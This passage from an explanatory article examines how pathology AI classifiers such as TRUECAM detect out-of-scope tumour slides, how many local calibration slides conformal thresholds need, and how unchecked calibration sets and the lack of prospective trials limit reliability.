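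TRUECAM then checks whether the slide is within the model's scope. The test used TCGA slides from 631 patients with tumours of the bladder, adrenal gland, uterus or eye. TRUECAM separated these patients from lung cancer patients with an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 89.8% for SNGP without patch removal and 87.6% for an ordinary network. But a threshold that caught 99% of out-of-scope patients also flagged 39% of lung cancer patients. If 10 in 1,000 patients were out of scope, that threshold would produce about 386 false alarms.

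The score uses only the 200 patches that look most familiar, so it can also miss an unseen tumour next to a known one, as ZIO's patch version can.

Conformal prediction limits the errors on slides that pass the scope check. With a 95% coverage target, TRUECAM reduced misclassifications among 89 patients from 14 to fewer than four and left about 15 patients undecided. When the researchers added an equal number of out-of-scope patients and turned off the scope check, only 47.8% of patients got a prediction set containing the correct label. This is close to the expected 47.5%, because half the patients had no correct label and the 95% target applied only to the other half.

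Some out-of-scope slides will always go undetected, so the team added conformal risk control, which widens the label sets until they meet the target on calibration data that includes both in-scope and out-of-scope patients. In their tests, coverage stayed close to 95% as the share of out-of-scope patients grew, though more patients were left undecided. A hospital would need examples of out-of-scope slides to make this adjustment, which it won't have for diseases it doesn't expect.

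A journal version followed in June 2026. According to Vanderbilt Health, it adds images from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong and cancers of the breast, brain and kidney. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2026) also mentions a test with 46 classes of cancer. Neither announcement gives false alarm rates.

### How many local slides?

A new laboratory needs about 100 calibration slides for a rough threshold and about 1,000 for a stable one. The conformal guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a laboratory has only one set, and the laboratory's false alarm rate depends on which slides are in it. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that coverage follows a beta distribution, which narrows as the calibration set grows. For a target false alarm rate of 5%, that distribution gives the following ranges.

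| Calibration slides | False alarm rate in 90% of cases | False alarms among 990 known slides |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.3% to 14.6% | 3 to 144 |
| 99 | 2.0% to 9.0% | 20 to 89 |
| 999 | 3.9% to 6.2% | 39 to 61 |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also says 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. Stricter thresholds require more calibration slides because the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration slides. With fewer than 99, a 1% threshold can't flag anything.

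These numbers assume independent slides. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the guarantee by recalibrating on 1,000 patches from the two new clinics, but their whole collection had only 50 slides, so many of those patches must have shared a slide, a stain and a patient. A laboratory can learn much less about its next patient from a thousand patches taken from a few slides than from a thousand slides.

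In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) try to reduce this burden by using other regions of the same slide to estimate how the scanner has shifted a patch's feature vector. Their method reduced the distance between feature vectors of the same tissue from different scanners by 16% to 39%. Most of the distance remained, so a hospital would still have to check its threshold.

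### When the calibration set contains the disease

Local recalibration can also make the detector miss an unseen disease. If slides of an unseen tumour enter the calibration set as "known tissue", their high scores raise the threshold. Suppose a detector scores every slide of the tumour above every slide of known tissue, and the laboratory calibrates it on 99 slides. The table shows how often it would flag the next slide of that tumour.

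| Tumour slides hidden among the 99 | 5% threshold | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% |
| 10 | 45% | 9% |

At the 1% threshold, a new slide must score higher than every calibration slide to trigger an alarm, so one unnoticed tumour among the calibration slides is enough to halve detection. Staff would see no sign of the problem, because false alarms would also fall.

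Bashari and colleagues measured the effect of mislabelled calibration images on a detector for everyday photographs. When 3% of the calibration images were unfamiliar ones mislabelled as familiar, the false alarm rate dropped to 0.5%, below the 1% target, and the detector caught about a third fewer unfamiliar images than with a clean set. Automatically deleting the highest-scoring 3% also removed familiar images and raised the false alarm rate to 2.7%, well above the target. Having an expert check the 50 highest-scoring images and remove only the confirmed outliers restored nearly all the lost detection.

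A pathologist could do the same with 50 slides. Many calibration slides will already have a diagnosis, so an obvious lymphoma is easy to exclude. The danger is greater when a laboratory calibrates on recent slides without checking them, or when a broad label such as "benign" covers conditions the model was not trained on.

### Prospective tests

Olsson and colleagues say they did not validate their method prospectively, and Dolezal and colleagues report no prospective test either. The TRUECAM team calls for trials in its preprint and acknowledges that it didn't test how pathologists would work with the system. The Berlin team's estimates of how many biopsies software could clear come from slides that pathologists had already diagnosed. Ianni, Soans and colleagues (2020), in *Tailored for Real-World*, came closer to routine conditions by testing a slide classifier on uncurated slides from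 several sites, but they emulated a prospective workload instead of running the software during live diagnosis.

A live test would show how many false alarms a laboratory gets from its real mix of slides and whether pathologists still respond to alarms after several months. The test would have to be large because, with 10 unseen slides in every 1,000, it would need about 10,000 slides to include 100 unseen ones.
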